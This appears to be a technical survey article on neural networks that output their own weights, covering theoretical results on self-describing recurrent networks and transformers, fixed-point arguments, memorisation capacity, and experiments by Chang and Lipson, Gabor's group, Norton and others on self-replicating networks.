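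A network with so few neurons can have unlimited memory because an activation in this model can have any number of digits. The proof encodes a stack of bits as one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. A stack with a 1 on top and a 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To put another 0 on top, the network divides this number by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 29/64. To read the top bit of a stack stored as *q*, a neuron computes 4*q* − 2 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives 1 for 13/16 and 0 for 29/64. Two such stacks can hold everything to the left and right of the machine's current place on its tape.

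The proof consists of explicit steps that a computer can carry out. Let net(*x*) be the text that lists the connections and weights of the network that simulates program *x*. Since net is computable, Kleene's theorem applies to *g*(*x*, *y*) = net(*x*) and gives a program *e* for which run(*e*, *y*) = net(*e*). The network that simulates *e* therefore outputs net(*e*), the list of its own connections and weights.

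That network can also be made to run any program *p*. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be net(*x*) if *y* is the word "describe", and run(*p*, *y*) otherwise. The resulting network outputs its own weights when given "describe" and does whatever *p* does on every other input.

Real hardware lacks the precision this construction needs. Each bit on a stack takes one base-4 digit, or two binary digits, so a stack of 1,000 bits needs an activation with 2,000 binary digits. The usual formats for activations have 16 or 32 bits in total. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) warns that trying to fit a Turing machine's tape into single neurons will quickly hit this limit. With finite precision and one step per input symbol, networks of simple on-off neurons recognise only what *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls regular languages, which are patterns that a fixed amount of memory can check,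 such as whether a text has an even number of commas. A network that writes out its own weights and then stops needs only finite precision, because it stores only a finite amount, but in this construction its activations would need thousands or millions of digits.

### Transformers and the single forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process each token by drawing on the tokens before it. A forward pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes transformers that must answer without first generating intermediate tokens as "far from Turing-complete". Under standard conjectures, no such transformer can determine, for maps of every size, whether one point can be reached from another along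 one-way streets.

If the model may write intermediate text before it answers, however, that text can serve as memory from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Their proof idealises attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects earlier tokens, and it uses numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removed the need for growing precision. In its construction, the number of weights and the digits per weight stay fixed, and only the context window has to grow with the memory the computation needs.

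Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer of finite precision cannot even do arithmetic on expressions of every length. This is compatible with Li and Wang's seemingly opposite result because Li and Wang adjust one component, the codes that mark how far apart two tokens are, as the window grows. Qiao and colleagues keep the formula for these codes fixed, so the rounded codes start to repeat in very long texts. They also proved that transformers working in a loop with external memory and simple tools are universal. A language model with a limited context window is thus much like a laptop, which can run any program that fits in its memory.

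The argument for recurrent networks also applies to Li and Wang's transformers if the position codes, which are computed from a formula, count as part of the interpreter. Some transformer could therefore write out all of its own weights as a long text. As with programs, this doesn't show that any existing model can do this.

The recursion theorem offers no such guarantee for a single forward pass, because its construction makes a program longer, while a network with a given architecture (its layout of neurons and connections) has a fixed number of weights. Lack of universality is not the obstacle, since the construction works even in Jones's tiny language without loops. The remaining question is whether some setting of the network's weights happens to describe itself.

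### One weight at a time

The obvious design has one output for every weight, but Chang and Lipson explain that it fails because the weights outnumber the outputs. If the last layer has *A* inputs and *B* outputs, it has *AB* weights, one for each connection. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that makes 1,000 weights. More outputs don't help, because each one adds another 100 weights. Even if the last layer has a single input, a bias or an earlier layer is enough to make the weights outnumber the outputs. Chang and Lipson also looked at two image generators, which used about 12 million and 1 million weights to produce pictures of 784 pixels. Schmidgall (2021) likewise points out in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that each additional output neuron needs at least one more weight.

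This argument counts the outputs of one forward pass, but a network can run many times. Chang and Lipson's network takes a position as input and returns the weight at that position, so it needs only one output, and 20,100 queries return all 20,100 weights. This is an indirect encoding, in which a small mechanism produces the parts of a large object on request. They took the idea from HyperNEAT, a method for evolving neural networks that Stanley and colleagues published in 2009. HyperNEAT describes a network by giving each connection a coordinate and a weight.

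The counting problem reappears at the network's input. Chang and Lipson encode a position as a list of 20,100 numbers, with a 1 at the queried position and 0 elsewhere. If each input feeds 100 neurons, as the layer sizes suggest, the first layer has about two million connections, a hundred times the number of positions to query. Chang and Lipson therefore gave this layer fixed random weights and did not count them among the weights the network has to return. This effectively makes the first layer part of the interpreter. The interpreter's description need not grow much, because a computer can regenerate such numbers from a short starting value.

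They decided against entering the position as a single number. There is a limit to how fast a network's output can change with its input, so positions 500 and 501 would get similar answers even if their weights are very different. But the position could also be written in binary, where fifteen digits distinguish 32,768 positions. A first layer from 15 inputs to 100 neurons has only 1,500 connections, and these could be ordinary weights, for a total of 21,600. The number of weights alone is therefore no reason to leave the first layer out of the description, although a network of this kind might be harder to train.

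Let *w* be the list of a network's weights and *F*(*w*) the list of its answers to all the position queries, in order. The network is a quine exactly when *F*(*w*) = *w*. This is a fixed point in the ordinary sense, unlike the one in Rogers's theorem, so the numbers themselves have to match.

### A network with two weights

The smallest interesting case is a single neuron with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and no bias. A fixed first layer turns each query into two inputs, which the neuron multiplies by its weights and adds up. If row *c* of a 2×2 matrix *A* holds the inputs for query *c*, the neuron's answer to that query is entry *c* of the product *Aw*, where *w* is the vector of the two weights.

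If the first layer turns query 1 into the inputs (1, 0) and query 2 into (0, 1), the neuron outputs *w*₁ for the first query and *w*₂ for the second, whatever the weights are. *A* is then the identity table, so every setting of the weights is a quine. Like a computer's memory, the network returns whatever is stored at the requested address, and the fixed layer alone locates it.

A different first layer is more selective:

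```
A = [ 0    2 ]
    [ 0.5  0 ]
```

The answer to query 1 is now 2*w*₂, and the answer to query 2 is 0.5*w*₁. With the weights (2, 1), the answers are 2 × 1 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so this network is a quine. Multiples of these weights, such as (4, 2) and (−6, −3), also give quines, because the first weight is still twice the second.

The weights (3, 1) break this pattern. The network outputs (2, 1.5), which is wrong in both places. If someone loads these outputs as the new weights, the network outputs (3, 1). Repeating this alternates between the two settings forever, so each setting returns after two steps, although neither outputs its own weights.

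If every number in *A* is multiplied by 0.9, a quine needs *w*₁ = 1.8*w*₂ and *w*₂ = 0.45*w*₁, so *w*₁ = 0.81*w*₁. Both weights must then be zero, and the zero quine is the only one left. Starting from (2, 1) and repeatedly loading the answers as new weights gives (1.8, 0.9), then (1.62, 0.81), with each pair 10 per cent smaller than the last. Chang and Lipson saw a similar decline towards zero in their much larger network.

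A first layer whose table has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) allows a non-zero quine only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = *bc*. The table above satisfies this equation because 1 × 1 = 2 × 0.5. Multiplying the table by 0.9 changes the right-hand side to 0.81, so the equation no longer holds and the non-zero quines disappear. Almost any other small change to the table would also have removed them.

### When a quine must exist

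Non-zero quines are much less of a coincidence when the interpreter adds a fixed offset, a number that can't be trained, to each answer. If it adds 0.19 to the shrunken table's answer to query 1, a quine has to satisfy *w*₁ = 1.8*w*₂ + 0.19 and *w*₂ = 0.45*w*₁, and the solution is (1, 0.45). The zero network is no longer a quine, because its answer to query 1 is 0.19.

An offset can also remove every quine. With the original table and an offset of 1 on query 1, a quine would have to satisfy *w*₁ = 2*w*₂ + 1 and *w*₂ = 0.5*w*₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *w*₁ = *w*₁ + 1, which is impossible.

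Limiting the size of the answers rules this out. Suppose the interpreter replaces any answer above 1 with 1 and any answer below −1 with −1. The same network then has the quine (1, 0.5), because its first answer is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, which becomes 1, and its second answer is 0.5.

This rescue works for networks of any size because of a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. In the form needed here, it states that a continuous function that sends every point of a box to a point of the same box has at least one fixed point. A function is continuous if its value never jumps as its input changes gradually.

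In the one-weight version, suppose the network's answer varies continuously with its weight *w* and stays between −1 and 1 whenever *w* does. The answer is then at least *w* when *w* = −1 and at most *w* when *w* = 1, so it must equal *w* for some value of *w* in this range.

For *n* weights, the box contains every list of *n* numbers between −1 and 1. A standard network only multiplies, adds and applies continuous functions, such as the one that replaces negative values with zero, so its answers change continuously with its weights. If the last step keeps each answer between −1 and 1, *F* maps the box into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem some list *w* in the box satisfies *F*(*w*) = *w*. Every architecture of this kind therefore has at least one quine. If a fixed offset also makes the all-zero network give a non-zero answer, that quine is not the zero quine.

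The proof guarantees less than it may seem to, because a non-zero quine can still be uninteresting. If each answer is half the queried weight plus 0.25, the only quine is (0.5, 0.5), and a million-weight quine under the same rule would be a million copies of 0.5.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the quine. Repeatedly loading the network's answers as its new weights can produce an endless cycle, even with a single weight. If the answer is 0.5 − *w*, the quine is 0.25, but a network that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 0.5. No program can determine in every case whether this procedure will settle down. Siegelmann and Sontag showed this for networks whose next state is *Az* + *c*, cut off at 0 and 1, where *z* is the present state. A larger version of the two-weight network, with an offset and the same cut-offs, follows exactly this rule when its answers are loaded as weights.

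Rounding causes a further problem because a computer cannot store every number in the box. If weights in the last example must be multiples of 0.1, the quine 0.25 is unavailable, and its neighbours 0.2 and 0.3 return each other. An architecture that must have an exact quine in theory may therefore have only approximate ones on a real machine.

### How much a quine can have learned

At finite precision, an architecture with *n* weights of *b* bits each has 2^(*nb*) possible weight settings. A program could go through them in order, compare each setting with the answers the network gives about its own weights, and list the settings that are quines. The architecture, its fixed parts and a quine's place in the list are then enough to specify that quine completely. The search would take far too long for any useful network, but the argument concerns only how much information the weights contain.

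If the list has *Q* entries, a place in it takes about log₂ *Q* bits. This limits what a quine can contain beyond what its architecture and fixed parts already determine. The two-weight network shows the range. Suppose each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes 4 bits, so there are 256 settings and each takes 8 bits to store:

| Fixed first layer | Quines among the 256 settings | Bits needed to pick one |
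|---|---|---|
| Identity | 256 | 8 |
| *A* | 8 | 3 |
| 0.9 × *A* | 1 | 0 |

With the identity, the weights can take any values. With *A*, the second weight can be any of the eight integers from −4 to 3, and the first must be twice the second. With the shrunken table, the weights hold no information, because anyone who knows the first layer can work them out.

The facts a network learns in training, such as people's birthdays, don't depend on its architecture. An architecture needs at least 2^1,000,000 quines to have one for every possible set of facts worth a million bits (about 125 kilobytes), but Brouwer's theorem guarantees only one quine. A network whose weights store a lot of learned content can therefore be a quine only if its architecture has an enormous number of quines.

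A designer can cheat by choosing the interpreter's offsets after training. For example, the table *A* turns the weights (3, 1) into the answers (2, 1.5). If the interpreter then adds the offsets 1 and −0.5, the answers become (3, 1), and the network is a quine. This works for any trained network, but only because the offsets contain the information that the network was missing. Von Neumann's complaint about overly capable parts applies here too. For a fair test, the designer has to settle the fixed parts before training, or give a description of them that is too short to contain the answers, such as a short starting value for a random number generator.

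The recurrent networks described earlier meet the requirement easily because their size is not fixed in advance and they write out their weights over many steps. The construction gives a self-describing network for every program *p*, whatever facts *p* contains.

### Bits stored and bits occupied

A network could also treat its own weights as facts to memorise, such as "the weight at position 4,017 is 0.23". Whether they would fit depends on how much the network can memorise compared with how much space its weights take up.

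Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can store in its weights. They used random data, which a model cannot compress by finding patterns. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possible tokens, and calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data using the trained model. As they added more data, this saving rose and then levelled off. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight in a 16-bit format and 3.83 in a 32-bit format, so doubling the space for each weight added only about a third of a bit. Their model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits of data in weights that occupied 110 million bits.

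Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, giving details such as their birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight if each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it came up 100 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the figure to 0.7.

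Training length and tuning affect these figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) therefore tuned their models much more thoroughly and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. The capacity of the model's core then grew exponentially with its width. But each person or thing in the data needed its own row in a table of weights, which made up 99 per cent of the model in the largest test. A self-description would have to cover this table as well. When every weight is counted, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on the larger datasets, with signs of levelling off.

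| Measurement | Bits occupied per weight | Bits of data stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit format | 32 | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit format | 16 | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 0.7 |

In every row, the weights take up at least four times as much space as the data they store. If the 16-bit figure held for Qwen3.6-27B, the model from the first section, it could memorise about 12 gigabytes of random data, but its weight file is 55.6 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the figure comes from models with at most about 20 million weights.

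These measurements are evidence against one route to a quine, in which a network memorises every digit of its weights as if they were random. Morris and colleagues point out that training may miss the best possible weights, so their figures are lower bounds on capacity and don't limit what any network could do. The identity network returns every bit of its weights because its first layer is wired to do so. A network whose weights follow a pattern can work them out from much less stored information, as the quine (2, 1) does when it computes each weight from the other.

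The gap would also shrink if an approximate description were enough. The 8-bit result suggests that the last digits of a weight contribute little to what a model has learned, so a description could leave them out. But even a description with 2 bits per weight would use all the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li found in their models, leaving none for the biographies.

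## How close has a trained network come to outputting its own weights?

Some trained networks can output approximations of their own weights. In the founding experiment, Chang and Lipson trained a network with 20,100 weights to return each one on request. In their best run, the typical error was about 0.0065 per weight. How small that is depends on the size of the weights, which they did not measure precisely.

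### The network and its loss

A fixed random layer turns each position into 100 numbers. These pass through two layers of 100 neurons and then to a single output neuron. The network has no biases, so it has 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 20,100 trainable weights.

Each position has its own input, which avoids the problem that plain numbers would produce similar outputs for neighbouring positions. If the positions were scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbours would be about 0.00005 apart, so the output would have to change about 2,000 times as fast as the input to match two neighbouring weights that differed by 0.1.

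Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called a loss. Chang and Lipson's *self-replicating loss* adds up the squared errors over all positions:

```
loss = sum over all positions c of (answer(c) − weight(c))²
```

In the two-weight network from the previous section, the weights (3, 1) gave the answers (2, 1.5), so the loss was 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, whereas a quine has a loss of exactly zero.

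In ordinary training, the right answers stay the same while the network's weights change, so a picture of a 7 is always labeled 7. Here the right answers are the weights themselves, and every adjustment to them also changes what the network should output. Updating the answers after each adjustment would have taken a lot of computation. Instead, Chang and Lipson copied the weights at the start of each epoch, which is one pass through all 20,100 positions, and used the copy as the right answers for that epoch. The network trained on random batches of 10 positions, so it adjusted its weights 2,010 times between copies.

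A fixed answer key can push the weights in the wrong direction. Take a network with a single weight *w* whose answer is 0.5*w* + 0.25, so it is a quine when *w* = 0.5. If *w* starts at 0, the answer is 0.25 and the target is 0. Training lowers *w* to lower the answer, which moves *w* away from 0.5. When *w* reaches −0.1, the answer is 0.2. Updating the key then changes the target to −0.1, so the error has grown from 0.25 to 0.3. Moving the weight towards the answer would have reduced the error, but with a fixed key, each update is calculated only to move the answer towards the weight. In a large network, each weight affects thousands of answers, so the method can still work, but even very small steps may raise the loss.

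### Gradient descent and hill-climbing

The loss before training was 90.16. Chang and Lipson compared six versions of gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Adamax did best over 30 epochs. The loss rose with Adagrad and exploded from the start with RMSprop. The fixed answer key may have contributed to these failures, but Chang and Lipson did not test this. After 100 epochs of Adamax, the loss was 32.10, about a third of its starting value.

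Chang and Lipson also tried hill-climbing, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps them only if the loss falls. Each epoch takes less computation than with gradient descent, but hill-climbing needed about 5,000 epochs to match what the plainest version of gradient descent achieved in 10. It substantially improved the weights from this version, but not those from Adamax. They concluded that Adamax had probably found a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves.

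### Regeneration

The best result came from a cruder step, which Chang and Lipson call *regeneration*. As in the two-weight examples, a program replaces the weights with the network's outputs, which takes 20,100 forward passes for this network.

Training with a fixed key leaves out regeneration. In the one-weight example, regeneration takes *w* from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.375 and 0.4375, halving its distance from the quine at 0.5 each time. In other networks, regeneration moves the weights away from a quine. For example, if the network's answer is 2*w* − 0.5, the quine is still at 0.5, but regeneration takes a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 and then to 0.9.

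Gradient descent on the full loss would adjust the weights at every step to bring the network's predictions closer to the targets. It would also shift each weight slightly towards the network's prediction of it. Alternating between training and regeneration roughly approximates this, with much larger shifts towards the predictions. Chang and Lipson alternated single epochs of Adamax with single regenerations, and after ten rounds the loss had fallen to 0.86.

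| Stage | Loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| 100 epochs of Adamax | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| Ten rounds with regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

Chang and Lipson describe the errors in the last column as average absolute differences, but dividing each loss by 20,100 and taking the square root gives exactly these figures. They are therefore root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large errors. The average absolute differences can't be higher than these figures and are probably somewhat lower.

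### Smaller errors or smaller weights?

Chang and Lipson checked whether regeneration lowered the loss simply by moving the network towards the zero quine. Regeneration alone shrank the weights to zero, but when they alternated it with training, the weights looked about as large as those of a normal network.

The check matters because shrinking the weights can lower the loss without making the predictions proportionally more accurate. If the network outputs 0.10 for a weight of 0.06, the squared error is 0.0016. If both numbers shrink to a tenth, the squared error falls to 0.000016, but the output is still two-thirds too high. Dividing the loss by the sum of the squared weights would correct for this, but Chang and Lipson report only how the weights looked in a plot.

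The starting loss puts an upper limit on the size of the initial weights. Before training, the network's answers are essentially unrelated to its weights, so the average squared error is roughly the average squared weight plus the average squared answer. A typical starting weight was therefore no larger than about 0.067. If the weights stayed that size, the error was at least 60 per cent of a typical weight after Adamax and at least 10 per cent after regeneration.

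Chang and Lipson also calculated a *self-replicating quotient*, a measure from Adams and Lipson's *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009). It compares, on a logarithmic scale, how likely a system is to produce a copy of itself with how likely the copy is to arise by chance. Chang and Lipson cite estimates of less than 0.69 for a set of simple self-replicating tiles and at least 46.05 for animals. Their network scored 6.44 after training with Adamax and 10.06 after regeneration. To calculate these scores, they assumed that a random network's outputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which they call "a big assumption".

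Both scores equal the negative natural logarithm of the mean squared error. The untrained network scores 5.41 by the same formula, so 100 epochs of training added only about one point. The zero quine's score would be infinite, so the quotient can't show whether the network found an interesting solution.

### A network that also reads digits

Chang and Lipson then trained a network to also recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Fixed random connections fed the position to 50 of the first 100 neurons and the image to the other 50. Ten extra outputs, one for each digit, brought the number of weights to 21,100. The training loss was the self-replicating loss plus a scaled loss for the digits.

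After 30 epochs, the network classified 90.41 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. An identical network that learned only the digits, without the second goal, reached 96.33 per cent.

The combined loss started at 1,072.05 and fell at first, then rose for the rest of the run, even though training was supposed to minimise it. The network kept improving at recognising digits while its predictions of its own weights got worse. Other versions of gradient descent gave the same pattern. When Chang and Lipson let training continue, the digit loss eventually levelled off and the self-replicating loss exploded.

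They concluded that the two goals compete and that training favours classifying the digits. They compared this to the way starving animals suppress reproduction to survive. Some competition is expected, since what a network learns limits which weight settings can be quines. But the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to a working self-description, because the final network didn't have one.

The rising loss may also reflect the training method. Learning the digits keeps changing the weights, and training with fixed targets doesn't move them back towards the network's predictions of them. Hill-climbing rejects changes that raise the loss, so it might have helped to separate the two explanations, but it was too slow to give useful results. Regeneration was not an option either, because every query also needs an image, and random images did not work well.

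### Is the result a quine?

The network is not a quine by the strict definition, because its outputs don't exactly match its weights. Chang and Lipson acknowledge that rounding makes a loss of exactly zero unlikely for any trained network except the zero quine.

*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) uses a looser definition, in which a network is an *ε-fixpoint* if it reproduces each of its weights to within ε. The paper is about networks that receive their weights as input, which the next section discusses, but the definition is useful here too. Whether a network meets it depends on the largest error in any weight, which Chang and Lipson don't report. A loss of 0.86 guarantees only that no weight is off by more than 0.93.

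How much error is acceptable depends on what the description is for. One wrong character can break a Python program, but a network often works almost as well after its weights are rounded. A practical test would be to load the weights a network outputs into a second network and see whether it behaves like the first. Chang and Lipson don't report such a test for their finished network. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) says that networks of this kind become infertile after some generations, because imperfect copying destroys their ability to do the second task.

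The description also omits the fixed first layer's roughly two million connections, and even the short random seed that could generate them. The layer's values were random and did not change in training, so training could not have stored the answers there. It is fair to count the layer as part of the interpreter, as long as the claim is only that the network describes its trainable weights.

Chang and Lipson compare their coordinate system to the description in von Neumann's machine, the function the network computes to the copier, and the random layer to the mechanism that builds the copier into the machine. The first comparison is weak because von Neumann's tape specifies one particular machine, while the coordinate system is the same for every network with this layout and contains no information about the value of any weight.

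Schmidgall objects that such networks are not truly self-replicating, because they depend on outside machinery for training and copying that they do not produce. This is a good reason not to call the network a self-replicator, but it doesn't count against self-description. A Python quine can't load and run its output either. Adams and Lipson treat self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on both a system and its surroundings, so whether a replicator is trivial depends on how much of the copying work its surroundings do.

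### Later attempts

Few researchers have tried to improve directly on the 2018 result. In *Autogenerative Networks*, Chang (2021) studied networks that generate other networks, also at a small scale. Most of the later work that Pedersen and colleagues review changed the task.

One exception is a 2021 study by Randazzo and colleagues, which addressed infertility. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Randazzo's group trained networks to act as "sinks", so that a parent with slightly altered weights still produces a child close to the original. The one-weight example with the answer 0.5*w* + 0.25 is a sink. If an error changes the weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the next two generations have weights of 0.55 and 0.525. But a sink also removes useful changes, so it fails von Neumann's requirement that a self-reproducing system pass on mutations. Randazzo's group got around this by copying some weights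 exactly and letting the network generate the rest.

In 2024, Shvartzman and Ram trained networks to copy a short binary code instead of their weights. Software translates the code into a Python program that defines the network's architecture and training settings, and copying errors act as mutations. In Pedersen and colleagues' system, a program copies the parent network exactly, and the parent then generates small changes to add to the copy, so it never has to output its existing weights. The network's output layer is fixed and random, because a trainable one would have more weights than the network could produce.

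A hobbyist used the same trick to output a whole network in one forward pass. The network has 1,020 weights, including biases, and its last trainable layer has 20 neurons. A fixed random table turns their activations into 1,020 outputs. The blog post *I Made A Neural Network That Prints Its Own Weights* describes a first attempt that ended with practically all the weights at zero.

For the second attempt, the author added a step after each layer that rescales the activations to a standard spread. The zero quine still exists, but tiny activations no longer produce tiny outputs, so the weights don't drift towards it. *I Fixed a Neural Network That's Supposed to Print Its Own Weights* reports a close but inexact match with non-zero weights. The published code moves each weight slightly towards the network's output 200,000 times, which amounts to regeneration in small steps. The result is less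 impressive than the number of weights suggests, because, given the fixed table, 20 numbers determine all 1,020 outputs. An exact quine of this design could therefore hold no more than 20 numbers' worth of content.

Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, achieved exact self-reproduction with weights that are not all zero, but designed the network instead of training it. It has 17,598 neurons that output only 0 or 1, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The network works as a small computer with 256 bytes of memory and runs a 27-instruction program. The program reads a description of the network and its initial memory from a tape, decodes it and outputs the result. It then rewinds the tape and copies it to the output, which is von Neumann's double use of a description. After 1,664,939 steps, the output is a complete specification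 of the network, its initial memory and its tape. Norton proved this in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Whole numbers make this precision possible. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is at least zero. If the cut-off is halfway between 0 and −1, noise smaller than 0.5 can't change the outcome. Norton says that trained networks, by contrast, lose information in every generation if they output only approximate weights. The sinks are a partial exception. They correct small errors in a parent's weights, but only by returning to a setting that training has already fixed.

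Norton's first version needs outside software to turn its output back into a running network. In a second version, a larger fixed network stores the computer as data and runs it. The stored computer writes a copy of itself into the next section of memory and transfers control to it, so no outside software is needed to rebuild it. In Norton's example, one generation takes about 96 billion steps.

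## Is reading or regenerating one's own weights the same as describing them?

Trained networks reproduce their weights far more accurately if they receive those weights as input. In 2019, Thomas Gabor and colleagues at LMU Munich trained small networks that received each weight's value along with its position, and these reproduced every weight to within 10⁻⁷. Chang and Lipson's network had to produce each value from its position alone, and the typical error in their best run was 0.0065.

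A network can also specify its weights without listing them, by outputting the program that trained it. Running that program again may produce the same weights. A complete specification can therefore come from inside the network, from a stored copy that it reads, or from a procedure for recreating the network.

### Passing the answer through

Gabor's networks have four inputs and one output. The inputs are the value of a weight and three numbers that give its position: its layer, the neuron it leads into, and its place among that neuron's connections. To apply network *N* to network *M*, a program feeds each of *M*'s weights to *N* and uses the answers as the weights of a new network:

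```
new weight = N(old weight, layer, neuron, connection)
```

The group calls this *weightwise application*, or self-application if *N* and *M* are the same network. An ε-fixpoint reproduces each of its weights to within ε under self-application. *Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization* (Zorn, Illium and colleagues, 2023) later set ε at 10⁻⁵ for networks with 26 weights.

According to *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, repeated self-application doesn't turn a network with random weights into a fixpoint, because its weights shrink to zero or grow without limit. Gabor's group therefore used self-training, which is gradient descent with each weight's value as both the input and the target. This is how they reached 10⁻⁷, usually with weights that were not all zero.

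A single neuron with four inputs and the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) solves the task easily. Its output always equals its first input, so when it receives its own weights one at a time through that input, it returns 1, 0, 0 and 0, which makes it an exact fixpoint. But it would also return another neuron's weights exactly, such as (7, −2, 3, 0.5), so its success doesn't depend on the weights being its own.

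The easy solution also explains why self-training works so well. Chang and Lipson's problem was that the right answers change during training. A network that copies its input to its output avoids this problem because each query includes the updated answer.

Larger networks of this type can be exact fixpoints in only two ways. They have no biases and don't cut off negative values, so however many layers they have, their output is *a* times the weight's value plus a term that depends on its position. For an exact fixpoint, (1 − *a*) times the value must equal the position term for every weight. Either *a* is 1 and the position term is always zero, so the network passes values through, or every weight is a linear function of its three position numbers. The group calls its fixpoints "non-trivial", but this rules out only cases such as the zero quine.

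### Why small errors grow

The single neuron also shows why repeated self-application fails. If its weights are (0.9, 0, 0, 0), each round squares the first weight, giving 0.81, then 0.6561, and so on towards zero. If the first weight starts at 1.1, it grows to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14. Only a first weight of exactly 0 or 1 stays the same.

Squaring a number close to 1 roughly doubles its distance from 1, so a neuron that starts with an error of 10⁻⁷ will fail the 10⁻⁵ test after seven rounds. In a pass-through network with three layers of weights, an error shared by all the weights along the path grows about fourfold each round.

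The group tested robustness to this kind of decay by disturbing a replicator by various amounts, applying it to itself repeatedly, and counting how many rounds it remained a fixpoint and how many it took to collapse or diverge. *Neural Self-Replication* (Illium, 2019) describes the 2019 version of the test. In the 2022 tests, some networks stayed fixpoints for a while even after noise larger than 10⁻⁵. On average, they lasted longer than perfect replicators that the group had constructed for an earlier study. Other networks, which had learned a harder second task, were much less robust.

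In *Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents*, Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev (2021) trained the sinks from the previous section, which shrink errors. Each sink is trained to output the offspring of a slightly altered neighbour rather than its own weights. To do this, it has to discard small differences in its input, which a pass-through network cannot do.

Gabor's group also put many networks into a shared population, called a soup. In an "attack", one network takes another's weights as input, and its outputs replace those weights. An attack by a network that outputs its input unchanged has no effect, which fits a remark by Zorn and colleagues that single attacks by mostly stable networks eventually lose their effect. Zorn, Altmann and colleagues note in *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups* that attacks alone don't produce stable replicators other than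 trivial ones. The soups therefore still need some form of training.

In one experiment with a soup of networks, each network had to estimate how accurately another replicated itself, given only an identification number. Because the input didn't contain the answer, the network had to learn it "by heart", and the answers changed as the other networks trained. With this task added, the networks' weights drifted apart, and after 7,000 rounds the soup had almost diverged.

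### Replicators as parts of a larger network

The 2022 paper presents *organism networks*, in which a small network, called a particle, replaces each weight. Each particle has a fifth input for a number *x*, which it should multiply by a fixed number *k*. *x* is set to zero when the particle replicates itself, and the other four inputs are set to zero when it acts as a weight in the organism.

A neuron can replicate itself and also do another task. A single neuron with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, *k*) replicates itself exactly and multiplies *x* by *k*, for any value of *k*. Knowing that it replicates itself therefore doesn't tell us what it does in the organism.

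In the first experiment, the organism learned to add two numbers, and all of its particles also became replicators. Illium and colleagues then fed each particle the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so that it output *k*. They used these outputs as the weights of an ordinary network, whose results differed from the organism's by at most 10⁻⁸. This simple query revealed more about each particle's role than its replication did.

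The second organism learned to classify handwritten digits in 15-by-15-pixel images with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Only about a quarter of its particles became replicators. When the experimenters replaced these with networks that always output zero, accuracy hardly changed, but replacing the others made the organism useless. Most of the replicators were connected to the edges of the image, which are usually blank. Illium and colleagues suggest that training on the digit task barely adjusted these particles, so they could become replicators. Looking for replicators is therefore a useful way to find parts that a network can do without.

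### Reading and changing weights during a run

In Gabor's experiments, a program outside the network selects which weight to feed it. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* had already described, in 1993, a network that makes this selection itself. Every connection has a binary address, and a group of output neurons, the analysing units, outputs the address to read. One step later, the weight at that address arrives at a special input called `val`. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten analysing units. It can read any of its weights, including those that control the analysing units.

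The outputs of neurons are rarely exact zeros and ones, so the design has to handle addresses that are slightly off. It adds up all the weights, multiplying each by a factor *g* that is 1 for an exact match and falls towards zero as the address gets further from the request:

```
val = sum over all connections of g(squared distance) × weight
```

Suppose the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 hold the weights 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, and the network requests 01. If *g* is zero for anything but an exact match, `val` is 0.5. If *g* is 0.1 for addresses that differ in one digit, `val` also includes a tenth of 0.2 and a tenth of 0.8, which brings it to 0.6. A gradual *g* lets gradient descent calculate how a small change in the request would have affected the result.

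A second group of neurons, the modifying units, specifies a weight's address in the same way, and another output determines how much to add to that weight. In principle, the network can thus learn a new way of learning and use it to change how it modifies its own weights.

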